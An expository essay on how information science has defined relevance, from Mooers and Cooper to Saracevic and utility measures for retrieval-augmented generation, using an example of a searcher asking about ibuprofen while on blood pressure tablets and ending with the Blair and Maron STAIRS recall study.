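# What the debate over search relevance teaches about inferring what users want

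## Search requests, information needs and what relevance means

Information retrieval is the branch of computing and library science that studies how to search a large collection for the documents a particular person needs. Web search engines are its best-known product. Its central term is relevance, which means whatever makes a document a good result for someone. Researchers agree that a search system should return relevant documents, but since the 1950s they have disagreed about whether that means documents on the subject of the request, documents that fit the searcher's situation, or documents that prove useful. People who build search systems test them by counting relevant results, so a team that uses the wrong definition of relevance will improve its system in the wrong way.

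### From a task to a typed request

People mostly search because they are in the middle of doing something else. In *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), Andrei Broder described how a task gives rise to an information need, which the person puts into words, usually in their head, and then turns into a query. The task is what the person is trying to get done. The information need is what they lack and want to know or have in order to continue, even if they can't say what it is. The request, also called a query when given to a search engine, is the words they give the system.

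A person who is in pain and takes tablets for high blood pressure searches for "ibuprofen side effects" one evening. Their task is to decide whether to take a dose of ibuprofen that night. Their information need is to know whether ibuprofen is safe for someone on those tablets. The need already leaves out parts of the situation, such as the deadline and the possibility that another painkiller would do. The query also leaves out the tablets and the decision, so a nursing student or a parent whose child has come out in a rash might type the same three words.

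The page *Side effects of ibuprofen*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), is a good match for those words. Its list of common side effects includes indigestion, nausea, headaches, a rash and dizziness. The list is exactly on the subject, but it doesn't settle whether this person should take the dose. The warning they need is on another NHS page, *Cautions with other medicines*, which lists medicines for high blood pressure among those to tell a doctor about before taking any type of ibuprofen.

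Even the right warning leaves the size of the risk unclear, because it depends on which tablets the person takes. *Triple whammy*, a page on drug interactions from New Zealand's Health Navigator, explains that doctors often treat high blood pressure with a diuretic, which makes the body shed water, and either an ACE inhibitor or a related drug called an angiotensin receptor blocker. Those are safe together, but adding an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen can damage the kidneys. With beta blockers or calcium channel blockers, which are also common, the harm to the kidneys may be smaller, though patients still need to be very cautious. Our searcher may not know that the name of the tablets matters, in which case more careful wording would not have added it to the request.

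People leave out even things they do know, and Robert Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* suggests why. It distinguishes four levels of need. The "visceral" need may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person cannot express. The "conscious" need is a rambling mental description of it. The "formalized" need is a clear statement of the question, such as "can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The "compromised" need is the question as the person recasts it to suit what they expect the files to hold. "Ibuprofen side effects" is an example, because it sounds like the title of a page that probably exists. On this account, searchers drop the personal details to fit the system, which is sensible if the system is a catalogue of titles.

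Taylor drew on taped interviews, 60 to 90 minutes long, with librarians and information specialists who served demanding technical clients. The interviewees took it as obvious that people seldom begin by asking for what they want. One request for an address from a directory became a search on molds, and a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* became a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Most of the librarians thought the critical question to ask a client was why they wanted the information, since people who cannot define what they want can often explain what they need it for. These accounts are recollections, and Taylor admitted that nobody had quantitative data. Librarians will also remember the requests that changed better than the dozens that needed no clarification.

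Researchers later measured at least the last step, from a need already in words to a request. *Where Do Queries Come From?* (Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) described a data set in which 108 people each gave the first query they would use to find out how to cook beef stroganoff for a dinner party. After the researchers standardized capitals, word endings and spelling, 19 different wordings remained. The average across a hundred written descriptions of needs was 58 different queries per description, so stroganoff seems to have been one of the less varied cases. Because everyone had read the same description, these figures don't include whatever people lose before they have words for the need.

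Inferring the need from the request is harder still. Broder sorted web searches by intent, or what the user wants to achieve: to learn something (informational), to reach a particular site (navigational), or to do something such as shop or download a file (transactional). A pop-up survey of AltaVista users in 2001, with 3,190 valid replies, put informational searches at about 39%, while Broder's reading of 400 queries from the search engine's log put them at 48%. Only about one in ten users who saw the survey answered it, so the gap between the estimates is not a reliable measure of how often queries were misread. Still, Broder called inferring intent from a query "usually a wild guess". The classes are also very coarse, and labelling "ibuprofen side effects" informational does not reveal the user's concern about blood pressure tablets.

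People who deal with customers face to face get round this by asking. CHSS's *Heart Education Awareness Resource and Training through eLearning (HEARTe)*, a course from a Scottish health charity, includes a scripted scene in which a woman asks at a pharmacy for ibuprofen for her sore knees. The person at the counter asks what else she takes. She says she takes only her blood pressure tablets, and the pharmacist then tells her that she can't take ibuprofen with them and suggests paracetamol. She had not realised that the two were connected. Because the scene is scripted, it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a single question can be enough to obtain a missing fact that the customer knows but would not have thought to mention.

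Like a search engine, an AI assistant (a conversational program such as ChatGPT or Claude) has to infer a need from a few words that only partly convey it. The search engines that Broder described mostly returned existing pages, and searchers got past some of the wrong guesses by choosing among them. An assistant writes a new answer, so a wrong guess about the need becomes part of the text, and the reader may not notice it. Some assistants also act, by buying things or changing files, and then a wrong guess has effects outside the conversation. But an assistant can ask what the user needs, as staff at the pharmacy counter do, and the user can add what the first request left out in later turns. As early as 1959, the computing pioneer Calvin Mooers wrote that a customer comes to a retrieval system "in a state of ignorance", has trouble specifying information he doesn't yet have, and should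 get help with this from the machine. BCS IRSG's *1959*, a post on the site of a British specialist group for information retrieval, reproduces part of his paper.

### How relevance became the yardstick

Mooers had also named the field. Garfield (1997), in *A Tribute To Calvin N. Mooers, A Pioneer Of Information Retrieval*, cites the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which traces the term "information retrieval" to a 1950 bulletin of Mooers's company. Mooers's usual definition, from 1951, describes retrieval as the process by which a person converts a need for information into a list of documents useful to them. Tefko Saracevic, in *Why is relevance still the basic notion in information science?*, points out that this definition does not contain the word "relevance" and that "useful" expresses the idea instead.

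Librarians worked for a long time without a notion of relevance. Saracevic (2007), in a review of the research on relevance, explains that cataloguers recorded what a document was about and took the searching for granted. The retrieval pioneers also wanted to specify the search in enough detail for a machine to carry it out. They needed a notion of relevance because a search can fail to produce what somebody wanted.

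They first discussed failure in terms of "false drops", the unwanted documents that came out with the wanted ones. Mooers sold a system that stored a document's subject terms as notches on the edge of a card. Each term had a random code, and the codes for all of a document's terms shared the same space. That saved room, but the notches for several terms could by chance form the code of another, and then the card of an unrelated document dropped out of the pack with the right ones. Garfield recalls the number as small and tolerable. Anyone can recognise a false drop of this kind by comparing the document with the search terms, without consulting the person who asked. By that test, the list of side effects is a good result for "ibuprofen side effects".

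In 1955 Allen Kent and three colleagues proposed scoring retrieval systems with two numbers, and relevance went from a background assumption to something testers counted. One number was recall. According to Saracevic, they called the other "relevance", and the field later renamed it precision to avoid confusion. (White, in *The dawn of computers* (2022), gives the original word as "pertinency".) The older usage was still around in 1967, when a US government bibliography, the National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of Information Systems*, used "relevance ratio" for what is now called precision.

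- Precision = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all documents retrieved
- Recall = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Suppose a judge, the person who decides which documents are relevant to a request, marks 20 leaflets in a collection of 1,000 health leaflets as relevant to "ibuprofen side effects". A search system returns 25 leaflets, including 10 of those 20. Precision is 10/25, or 40%, and recall is 10/20, or 50%. Both numbers are needed to evaluate a system. One that returned all 1,000 leaflets would have 100% recall but 2% precision, while one that returned a single relevant leaflet would have 100% precision but 5% recall.

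Both numbers depend on the 20 leaflets the judge called relevant. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) explains that testers compare what the system retrieved with what a user, or someone standing in for the user, assessed as relevant, and treat the human assessment as the gold standard. A second judge, who knows about the blood pressure tablets and the decision tonight, finds only 4 leaflets in the whole collection that would help, and only one of them is among the 25 the system returned. For the same search results, precision falls to 1/25, or 4%, and recall to 1/4, or 25%.

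### A general form for relevance

Under Saracevic's general definition, relevance relates an information object, such as a document, to a context, such as a request, a task or a person's state of mind. The relation is based on some property, such as being on the same topic or being useful, and it holds to some degree. The two judges disagree because they used different contexts and properties, and neither made a mistake. The first judge compared the NHS list of side effects with the three typed words by topic and gave it a high score. The second considered how useful the list would be to a person with a decision to make and scored it close to nothing. An earlier version of the definition, which Saracevic published in 1975, also specified who determines the relevance, whether user, judge or information specialist, and this example shows why one might want to restore that part.

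Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, a history that covers about 160 papers, tried to list the kinds of relevance. The relevant item can be the document, a stand-in for it such as a title or abstract, or the information a reader takes from it. It can be relevant to the person's problem, their information need, their request in ordinary language, or the query in the system's own language (with a modern search engine, the last two usually coincide). Any of these pairs can match by topic, task, context (everything else that affects the search), or any combination of the three. That makes 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 kinds, and each can change over time as the searcher learns something or the problem shifts.

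Of the 84 kinds of relevance, the one that matters to the searcher is whether the information they take away bears on their actual problem, in topic, task and context together. Mizzaro arranges the other kinds by how near they come to this one, and the nearer a kind comes, the harder it is to measure. He cites David Ellis, who in 1984 called this a "paradox of relevance". One judge can check hundreds of leaflets against a three-word query in a sitting. But to find out whether a leaflet helped someone decide about a dose, a tester would have to know who they were, what they took and what they did that night.

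Hardly anyone in the field disputes the general form, and almost every definition of relevance fits it. Researchers disagree about which property and whose context should count.

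## Arguments over whether relevance is about topic, situation or usefulness

Brian Vickery was the first to write about the disagreement in print. In two papers for a 1958 conference on scientific information, he distinguished relevance to a subject from "user relevance", which depends on what the person needs. Saracevic points out that the later arguments were mostly about which of the two comes first.

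### Relevance as a step in a proof

In 1971 William Cooper tried to define relevance without relying on anyone's opinion. He started with a yes-or-no question and wrote its two answers as statements, one the negation of the other. He then considered which sets of sentences in the system's store would prove one of the statements. Such a set is minimal if removing any sentence makes the proof fail. A sentence is logically relevant to the question if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

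Mizzaro gives the definition in symbols. Let s be a stored sentence, r one of the two answers and M a set of stored sentences, and read ⊨ as "entails":

s is relevant to r if there is some M such that s ∈ M, M ⊨ r, and M − {s} ⊭ r

Suppose the question is whether someone who takes ramipril, a common blood pressure tablet, should talk to a doctor before taking ibuprofen. The store holds three sentences:

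1. Anyone who takes medicine for high blood pressure should talk to a doctor before taking ibuprofen.
2. Ramipril is a medicine for high blood pressure.
3. Ibuprofen can cause indigestion.

Sentences 1 and 2 together entail "yes", and neither does so alone, so they form a minimal set and both are relevant. Sentence 3 is not relevant, because the proof works just as well without it. This is already very different from matching words, since sentence 2 doesn't mention ibuprofen and sentence 3 could come from the list of side effects.

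The premises have to come from the store. Otherwise, one could make almost anything relevant to anything by adding a suitable premise. For example, one could pair sentence 3 with "if ibuprofen can cause indigestion, people on ramipril should talk to a doctor".

Cooper extended the definition from sentences to documents by counting a document as relevant if at least one of its sentences is. A thick drug handbook that mentions ramipril once is then as relevant as a leaflet devoted to the interaction. Cooper distinguished relevance from utility, his word for what a document is worth to the person who gets it, so he didn't mean the definition as advice on what to read. He thought utility also depended on such things as accuracy, credibility, recency and who the author was.

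Cooper needed separate words for relevance and utility because utility depends on the reader and relevance, in his sense, doesn't. A second leaflet that repeats sentence 1 is just as relevant as the first, because it forms its own minimal set with sentence 2, but it is of little use to someone who has just read the first. A leaflet that wrongly tells people on blood pressure medicine to take ibuprofen without asking anyone is also relevant, since a false premise can entail an answer just as a true one can. In 1973 Cooper argued that systems should be evaluated by utility, and proposed measuring it by the user's own valuation.

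Logical relevance demands proof, but few documents prove anything about a particular person. According to the New Zealand page on drug interactions, ibuprofen can damage the kidneys of someone who takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic. This doesn't prove that tonight's dose will, but anyone deciding about the dose would still want to read the page. Later logicians relaxed the requirement. In the early 1990s, for example, Peter Bruza and Theo van der Weide counted a document as relevant if the query followed from it "plausibly", under weaker rules than strict deduction. Patrick Wilson had already gone further in 1973 by changing whose premises go into the argument.

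### Relevance to one person's situation

Wilson had trained as a philosopher and worked as a librarian, and White (2019), in *Patrick Wilson*, credits him with applying philosophical analysis to what he had learned as a bibliographer. His 1973 paper kept Cooper's idea that relevant information helps to settle a question. But the question had to be one that the particular person was concerned about, and the premises included what that person already knew. Wilson also allowed probability and inductive logic, so a document could be relevant by making a conclusion more likely. He called the result situational relevance.

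Our searcher knows that they take blood pressure tablets, and their concern is whether to take a dose tonight. The NHS warning about blood pressure medicines connects with both, so it is situationally relevant. So is the New Zealand page, which makes harm seem more likely but doesn't prove it. The list of side effects adds very little. These judgments could easily be reversed for the nursing student who typed the same three words.

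The best argument for Wilson's definition is that good human advisers work this way. In a 1968 book, he contrasted two kinds of helper, which White describes as ideal types. An "aid" knows the catalogues and can produce whatever they list under a heading. A "consultant" understands the inquirer's purposes, knows what the literature says, and may say that no reading will help. The pharmacist who asks what other medicines a customer takes acts as a consultant, while a search engine that matches three words acts as an aid.

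The pharmacist can ask questions, but a search engine has only the three words, and so does a judge who marks leaflets for a test. Wilson wanted libraries to index writings by how they might help individuals as well as by subject, but White says Wilson saw little hope of this happening.

Even what a person already knows can be a poor guide to what is relevant to them. Someone who takes a diuretic for high blood pressure may think of it only as a "water tablet", so they could read the warning about blood pressure medicines without seeing that it applies to them.

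### Relevance as a change of mind

Stephen Harter defined relevance by what happens in the reader's mind. *Psychological relevance and information science* (Harter, 1992) took a theory that Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson had developed to explain conversation and applied it to document searching. In their theory, other things being equal, something a person hears or reads is more relevant the more it improves the person's understanding of the world, and less relevant the more mental effort it takes to process. The theory has no units for improvement or effort and only compares one input with another.

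On this account, a document about something else can be highly relevant. A short page on paracetamol for pain isn't about ibuprofen and proves nothing about its safety, yet it might change our searcher's whole view of the evening's problem in under a minute. A specialist paper on blood flow in the kidney could have as large an effect, but it takes so much work to read that it counts as less relevant than the paracetamol page. Patrick Wilson had made a similar point about effort in 1977. If two sources agree, he wrote, the second adds at most some confirmation, and if they disagree, the reader has the extra work of deciding which to believe.

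Harter emphatically rejected topical relevance, using his own research as evidence. *Relevance reconsidered* (Saracevic, 1996) describes how Harter wrote a paragraph stating his information need, then showed that a search based on it would have missed several relevant articles he had found by other routes. This is one expert's explanation, after the fact, of why he liked some articles, so it proves little about other people. Expertise matters a good deal because a reader who knows a subject well can see the use of an apparently unrelated article, while a beginner mostly has to go by the words.

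There is better evidence that off-topic documents can matter. Over about a decade, Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser used publications alone to look for causal links between medical phenomena that nobody had connected. Saracevic reports that clinical tests later confirmed links they had found. The documents they combined were relevant to medical questions, but a topic search on those questions would have missed them. Cooper's definition can explain this as well as Harter's, since two papers on different subjects may supply the two premises of one proof.

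Critics of Sperber and Wilson complained that their theory left out human motives, and the complaint applies to Harter's version too. A lively article about the invention of ibuprofen would teach our searcher several new things for very little effort. That would count toward its psychological relevance, even though the article has no bearing on what they are trying to decide. No one had tested Harter's version when Saracevic reviewed it in 2007, and Harter had discussed how difficult testing it would be.

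We can compare how relevant five pages are to our searcher. To judge logical relevance, we use the question of whether people who take the searcher's tablets should talk to a doctor first.

| Page | Topical | Logical | Situational | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of ibuprofen's side effects | Yes | No | Barely | Slightly |
| Warning about blood pressure medicines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
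| The same warning on another site, read second | Partly | Yes | Barely | Barely |
| Paracetamol for pain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The invention of ibuprofen | Partly | No | No | Yes |

### Relevance that changes during the search

These judgements also depend on when the person reads each page. In a 1990 review, Linda Schamber, Michael Eisenberg and Michael Nilan made timing central to their definition of relevance as the user's judgement, at a certain point in time, of how well some information relates to their information need. They called relevance dynamic and multidimensional, but insisted that researchers could still measure it systematically.

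Relevance can be measured even though it keeps changing, because it changes with the person's circumstances, and a researcher can record those. Suppose our searcher opens the New Zealand page first. They don't yet know that the type of tablet matters, so they close it. Ten minutes later, after reading the NHS warning, they fetch the packet from the bathroom, and now the New Zealand page is the one they most want. Once they have taken paracetamol and gone to bed, the page is no use to them again. A researcher who asked at each point would get three clear answers, with a reason for each. The Syracuse review proposed research along these lines to find out what criteria people apply, how consistently they apply them, which clues in a document they use, and whether a system could recognise the same clues. Later interview studies examined the criteria.

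Saracevic wrote that defining relevance as something that changes with the situation was close to a truism, and that the review never really explained what a situation is. He thought more highly of the research that followed. He also complained that people who studied situations had forgotten the search system, just as people who built systems had forgotten the user.

Measurements of relevance can also be hard to use. An engineer who knows what one person wanted at a particular moment still doesn't know what to show the next person who types the same words. Swanson thought in 1986 that this problem was "essentially intractable" for retrieval. He preferred to work with what he called objective relevance, a logical relation between the request and the document that holds whether or not the requester notices it. Two decades later, Saracevic judged that results in practice favored the pessimists,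 since nobody had managed to build much of subjective relevance into retrieval algorithms.

### When the searcher is wrong about relevance

Birger Hjørland, a Danish information scientist, thinks that whether a document is relevant depends on the state of knowledge in the subject, and that users can be as wrong about relevance as about anything else. He objects to the psychological approach because it makes relevance the user's own judgement, which the user can't be mistaken about. In a 2002 paper he rejected studying knowledge by studying individuals, and argued for seeing what an individual knows in its historical, cultural and social setting.

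The person with the water tablet is a good example for Hjørland's view. They dismiss the warning because they don't count a diuretic as blood pressure medicine, so a definition that relies on their verdict has to mark the warning as irrelevant. For Hjørland it is still relevant, because of what pharmacologists know about diuretics and ibuprofen. The same person would be delighted with an old web page claiming that ibuprofen is harmless with any blood pressure tablet, since it settles their question and takes seconds to read. The page even counts as logically relevant under Cooper's definition, but Hjørland can call it a bad result because it contradicts what pharmacologists know.

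But experts can disagree about "the state of knowledge in the subject", so a tester has no single standard to look up. Hjørland himself showed that four schools of thought about knowledge (empiricism, rationalism, historicism and pragmatism) each lead to a different criterion of relevance. Two competent doctors could pick different papers on the same question if one trusts only patient data and the other reasons from how the kidney works. Testing a search system this way would mean choosing which experts to believe and paying them to read the documents.

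An expert on the subject may also know little about the person searching. A pharmacologist can say which combinations of drugs are dangerous without knowing that our searcher stopped taking their tablets last month or can't follow a journal article. Hjørland's argument gives good grounds for overruling users on matters of fact, but much weaker grounds for overruling them about what they already know or are trying to do.

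### Saracevic's five kinds, and weak and strong relevance

Instead of choosing between these positions, Saracevic proposed in 1996 that several relations operate at once whenever somebody searches. He listed five kinds of relevance, and kept the list almost unchanged in 2007:

- System relevance relates the query to what the software retrieves. If the software ranks pages by how often the three words occur, a page stuffed with those words comes first.
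- Topical relevance relates the subject of the query to the subject of the document. The list of side effects does very well.
- Cognitive relevance, or pertinence, relates the document to what the person knows. The warning does well if it is new to our searcher and they can understand it.
- Situational relevance relates the document to the task or problem, here the decision about tonight's dose. The warning does well again, and so does the page on paracetamol.
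- Affective relevance relates the document to the person's goals, emotions and motives. Our searcher is in pain and would like permission to take the tablet, so a page that advises taking it with food may please them more than the warning does.

Saracevic treats utility as another name for situational relevance, but the distinction is useful. The warning is situationally relevant because it bears directly on our searcher's decision. If they would have taken paracetamol anyway, though, the warning changes nothing and its utility that evening is close to zero.

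Erica Cosijn and Peter Ingwersen built on the list in 2000, but argued that affective relevance is a dimension, like time, that applies to all the other kinds except system relevance, rather than a separate kind. They also added a kind for the social and cultural setting in which a person sees their task.

The list is useful mainly because it shows what a test compares. Precision measures how far system relevance agrees with one of the other kinds, usually topical. The two judges whose verdicts gave the same search scores of 40% and 4% were applying topical and situational relevance, respectively. Saracevic concluded that none of the five is the only relevance that counts. That may be true, but it doesn't help a tester who must produce one score when the kinds conflict, as they do here. Saracevic distinguished models, which list what is involved, from theories, which explain and predict,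 and in 2007 he wrote that the field was still looking for a theory.

He did add a simpler division between "weak" and "strong" relevance. Weak relevance is a direct match between the topic of a query and the topic of a document. Strong relevance goes beyond that match and depends on a person reasoning from the document to their own problem. He associated weak relevance with systems and strong relevance with people, but admitted that the labels were arbitrary. Weak relevance is also hard to achieve, because words are ambiguous and two search programs can return different results for the same query and documents.

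People disagree about whether strong relevance has to build on weak relevance. Dagobert Soergel thought in 1994 that it does. In his scheme, a document is topically relevant if it can help to answer the user's question. It is pertinent if it is topically relevant and the user can understand and use it, and it has utility if it is pertinent and also tells the user something new. This accounts for the journal article that is too difficult and the warning that our searcher has already read. But the page on paracetamol doesn't help to answer a question about ibuprofen, so in this scheme it can't have utility, however much it helps the searcher. One could count the page as topically relevant by saying that the real question was what to take for the pain. But then "topical" no longer refers to the topic of the request, and a judge needs to know the person's situation to apply even the most basic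 test.

### The case for judging by topic

Much of this criticism of topical relevance is sound, but system builders had reasons to keep using it. Robert Fairthorne argued in 1963 that testers should measure relevance only from the words in the document and the request. He said that once they consider users as individuals, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. The example supports his argument. A page on paracetamol helps our searcher, but a page on the local pharmacy's opening hours might help them more, and so might a bus timetable if the pharmacy is across town. All three might deserve a place in the results, but a judge with only the three words to go on has no principled way to decide when to stop adding pages.

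In the early 1970s, Douglas Foskett distinguished a public notion of relevance from a private one. He kept the word "relevance" for the relation between a document and a request, which people in a field can settle by general agreement. He called the relation between a document and one person's need "pertinence", and treated it as private to the user. The public notion suits testing because someone other than the user can apply it. Another judge can return to the same request and documents a year later, and a tester can use one set of judgments to compare any number of systems. Later experiments found that judges disagree about topic too, but they are at least looking at the same request and documents.

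Topical relevance is a proxy for what searchers want, and testers measure it because it is easier to observe. How good a proxy it is depends on how often a page on the right topic also helps the searcher. In 1960 M. E. Maron and J. L. Kuhns distinguished relevance to the request from relevance to the need and, in Mizzaro's account, confirmed by experiment that the two are related. A nursing student who wants to learn the side effects of ibuprofen gets exactly what they need from a topical match, but our searcher doesn't, and a topical test can't distinguish the two cases. William Hersh, writing about medical searching in 1994, called topical relevance "ineffective for measuring the impact that systems have on users". This is a serious fault in medicine, where a search may end in a decision about treatment.

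### When a language model reads the results

The newest turn in the dispute came when language models began to read search results. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system passes the documents it finds, with the user's question, to a language model, which writes an answer. The user may never open the documents. In *Beyond Relevance*, a proposal for a conference tutorial, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that these search systems should aim for a new sort of utility, which is how much the retrieved information improves the model's answer. This is attractive partly because it is easier to measure than utility to a person. Researchers can run a model with and without a document as often as they like.

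A common method starts with a reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct. The utility of a document d is then a difference between two scores:

utility of d = score of the answer written with d − score of the answer written without d

One way to score an answer is to count the words it shares with the reference. The F1 score does this by combining precision and recall, applied to words instead of documents:

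F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the request is "ibuprofen side effects" and the reference answer is "indigestion, nausea, headaches, rash, dizziness". Without any documents, the model writes "nausea, indigestion, drowsiness". Two words match, so it scores 4/8, or 0.5. With the NHS list, it names all five side effects and scores 1, so the list's utility is +0.5. With the warning instead, it writes "nausea, indigestion; ask your doctor if you take blood pressure medicine". Only two of those eleven words match, so it scores 4/16, or 0.25, and the warning's utility is −0.25. By this measure, the warning made the answer worse, even though it might have kept our searcher from taking a harmful dose.

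Zhang and colleagues list several other measures, including the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after reading the document and the attention it gives each document as it writes. Where no reference answer exists, an advanced model can write a provisional one and then mark which documents were useful for it, so no human labels are needed.

Patrick Wilson judged relevance against what the searcher already knew, but here the model's knowledge matters, because a document can be useful to one model and useless to another that already contains the information. A document's value can also depend on what else the system retrieves. If a model doesn't know what ramipril is, it may need both the general warning about blood pressure medicines and the sentence that identifies the drug to answer a question about ramipril. Most current methods score each document separately and could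 give both a zero, although both are relevant under Cooper's definition.

How well utility scores serve the user depends on the reference answer. In the example, someone wrote that answer from the three typed words, so every score reflects a judgement about topic. If a grader that checks for correctness replaced the word count, the warning would no longer be penalised for its extra words, but it would still get no credit, because the reference doesn't mention blood pressure tablets. Provisional answers have the same weakness, because a model that has misread the need will mark documents as useful if they support its misreading. The same calculation would favour the warning if the reference answer were written for a person in pain who takes ramipril and has to decide tonight, but whoever wrote it would first have to find out about the tablets.

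## Whether a satisfied user has been well served

A judge who sees only the query "ibuprofen side effects" can't know that the searcher takes blood pressure tablets. The searcher does know, so an obvious solution is to ask searchers how well the system served them. In the 1970s information scientists argued over how much weight to give the answers. In 1985 two of those scientists published a case in which expert users said in writing that they were satisfied with searches that had missed, on average, at least four-fifths of what they wanted.

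### Putting a price on a search

Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that the user's own estimate of what the output was worth to them would be close to an ideal measure if it could be properly quantified. In the sequel, *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (1973), he suggested measuring it in "utiles", or units of usefulness, which could be dollars. The tester asks users how many utiles they would have given up to use the system, then averages the answers over all searches to get the system's score. A system worth an average of $6 a search to its users is therefore better than one worth $4.

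A price reflects everything that matters to the user, including things a judge can't see, such as an hour wasted on useless pages.

Cooper admitted that the procedure was impractical as it stood. Our searcher, who is in pain, would have to say what ten minutes with a free search engine was worth in dollars. A rich person and a poor person would name different sums for the same help. Anyone who suspected that the answer might affect a future fee would have a reason to name a low sum.

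Testers therefore need a cheaper substitute, and Cooper offered two ways of choosing one. They can spell out the simplifying assumptions that lead from the full valuation to the substitute, and ask how plausible those are. Take precision as an example. Suppose that every relevant document is worth the same amount a, every irrelevant one wastes time worth b, the user looks at everything, and the values simply add up. If a system retrieves n documents and r of them are relevant, then

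value of the search = a × r − b × (n − r) = n × [(a + b) × precision − b]

Under these assumptions, if two searches return the same number of documents, the one with higher precision is worth more, so precision is a fair substitute for the price. But the assumptions aren't very plausible. They imply that a second copy of a warning is worth as much as the first, and that a passing mention of ramipril is worth as much as the page that answers the question.

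Cooper also proposed running what he called validation experiments. Testers would put a sample of users through the full valuation, compute the simpler measures for the same searches, and see which came closest to the users' valuations. They would also have to decide whether even the best measure came close enough to be worth using.

The formula leaves out documents that the system failed to retrieve. Cooper thought recall by itself was not a meaningful measure of a system's performance. This is reasonable if the user's valuation is the standard, since nobody can put a value on a document they don't know exists.

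### Soergel's answer

In *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?* (1976), Dagobert Soergel argued that the utility of a search is how much it improves the user's performance of a task, and that satisfaction is a poor guide to it. He concluded that recall is unimportant or even harmful in many searches and vital in others. Someone cooking beef stroganoff for a dinner party needs one good recipe, and looking through thirty more would waste time. A lawyer may be satisfied with a search that finds fifty helpful memos, but still lose the case because it missed the one the other side produces in court.

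The two measures also give different results for the old web page that wrongly calls ibuprofen harmless with any blood pressure tablet. It scores well on Cooper's measure because our searcher might gladly have paid for it, but badly on Soergel's because it leads to a worse decision.

Cooper's position has some merit, though. Measuring task performance requires deciding what the task was, and the user usually knows that best. Performance also depends on much besides the search. Our searcher might take the dose and come to no harm, or read the right warning and ignore it.

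The tester can resolve part of the disagreement by waiting. A searcher who ended up in hospital would name a very different price for the page than they did that evening. But waiting doesn't help when the consequences never come to light. The lawyer may lose without learning that the files held a better memo, and would then value the search as highly as before. The argument continued in the same journal, which had already printed Robertson and Cooper's *In Defence of Relevance* (1974). It carried Cooper's reply to Soergel (1976) in the same issue as Soergel's article. To find out how often satisfied users miss things that matter, somebody had to look for what they had missed.

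### The lawyers who had finished searching

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, did this for a company defending a large lawsuit. The company had put just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into STAIRS, an IBM system that searched the full text for any combination of words the user specified. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as the City of San Francisco's $237 million suit against the builders of the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway over delays and cost overruns.

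The two lawyers who led the defence made 51 requests. A paralegal turned each one into queries and sent the lawyer copies of the results. The lawyer marked every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching. The lawyer and paralegal could discuss a request as often as they liked, and many queries went through ten or more revisions. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. This meant believing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, which the lawyers had set as the minimum they needed.

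Blair and Maron measured 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% the lawyers believed they had achieved every time.

Blair and Maron agreed with Cooper that utility mattered more than topic, so they counted a document as relevant only if the lawyer who had made the request found it useful. The two lawyers who declared the searches complete therefore also made the judgments that, without their knowing it, showed the searches were incomplete. We can't blame that finding on an outside judge who misunderstood the need.

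### Counting documents that nobody retrieved

A typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000, so a random sample of the whole collection would contain hardly any. Blair and Maron tried one and found no relevant documents. So they looked just outside the lawyers' own queries. If a successful query required four words to occur together, they listed the documents that contained three of the words but not the fourth, then those with only two, then those with only one. Four words give 14 such sets, which don't overlap with each other or with what the original query retrieved. They also widened the queries with synonyms.

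They then drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyer judged the documents without knowing that they came from a sample and not from one of his or her own searches.

Suppose a search returns 40 documents, and the lawyer finds 32 of them useful. The researchers then pick out 500 nearby documents that the search did not return. The lawyer finds 12 useful in a random sample of 50, which suggests that about 120 of the 500 are useful.

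- Precision = 32 ÷ 40 = 80%
- Recall = at most 32 ÷ (32 + 120), or about 21%

Apart from sampling error, the recall figure is a maximum, because any useful documents among the thousands outside the sampled sets would lower it. Blair and Maron thought they might not have found even half of what the lawyers missed. If they found exactly half, a search with an estimated recall of 20% really had about 11%.

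The work took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. A less thorough test would have given more encouraging results, because a tester who finds fewer missing documents reports a higher recall. Blair remarked that a sloppy evaluator could build a career on continually delivering good news. IBM had said that its internal studies of STAIRS showed recall of 80 to 90%.

### Why the lawyers didn't notice

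The lawyers were excellent judges of the documents in front of them. When the researchers sent some batches again weeks later, the lawyers never changed a document from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. They also knew the collection, because they and the paralegals had spent a year choosing its contents from a larger set. Sometimes they even said they remembered more documents than the search had found. They would then search for a while longer, and they always finished believing they had found the 75% of relevant documents they were aiming for.

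They remembered the gist of the documents, but STAIRS needed the exact words. For one request, the lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" with the relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident. Those who had been involved, and might have been to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. So the four-fifths of relevant documents that the search missed came disproportionately from the people with most to hide. A defence lawyer would badly want to read those documents before the other side did.

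The lawyers couldn't have solved this by using broader queries, because a single common word might retrieve over 10,000 documents. The paralegals had to add words until the pile was small enough to read. Blair and Maron worked out what this could cost. A query retrieves a relevant document through a given word only if the searcher thinks of the word and the document contains it. If each of those has a probability of 0.7, then for a query of five words the chance is

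(0.7 × 0.7)⁵ = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

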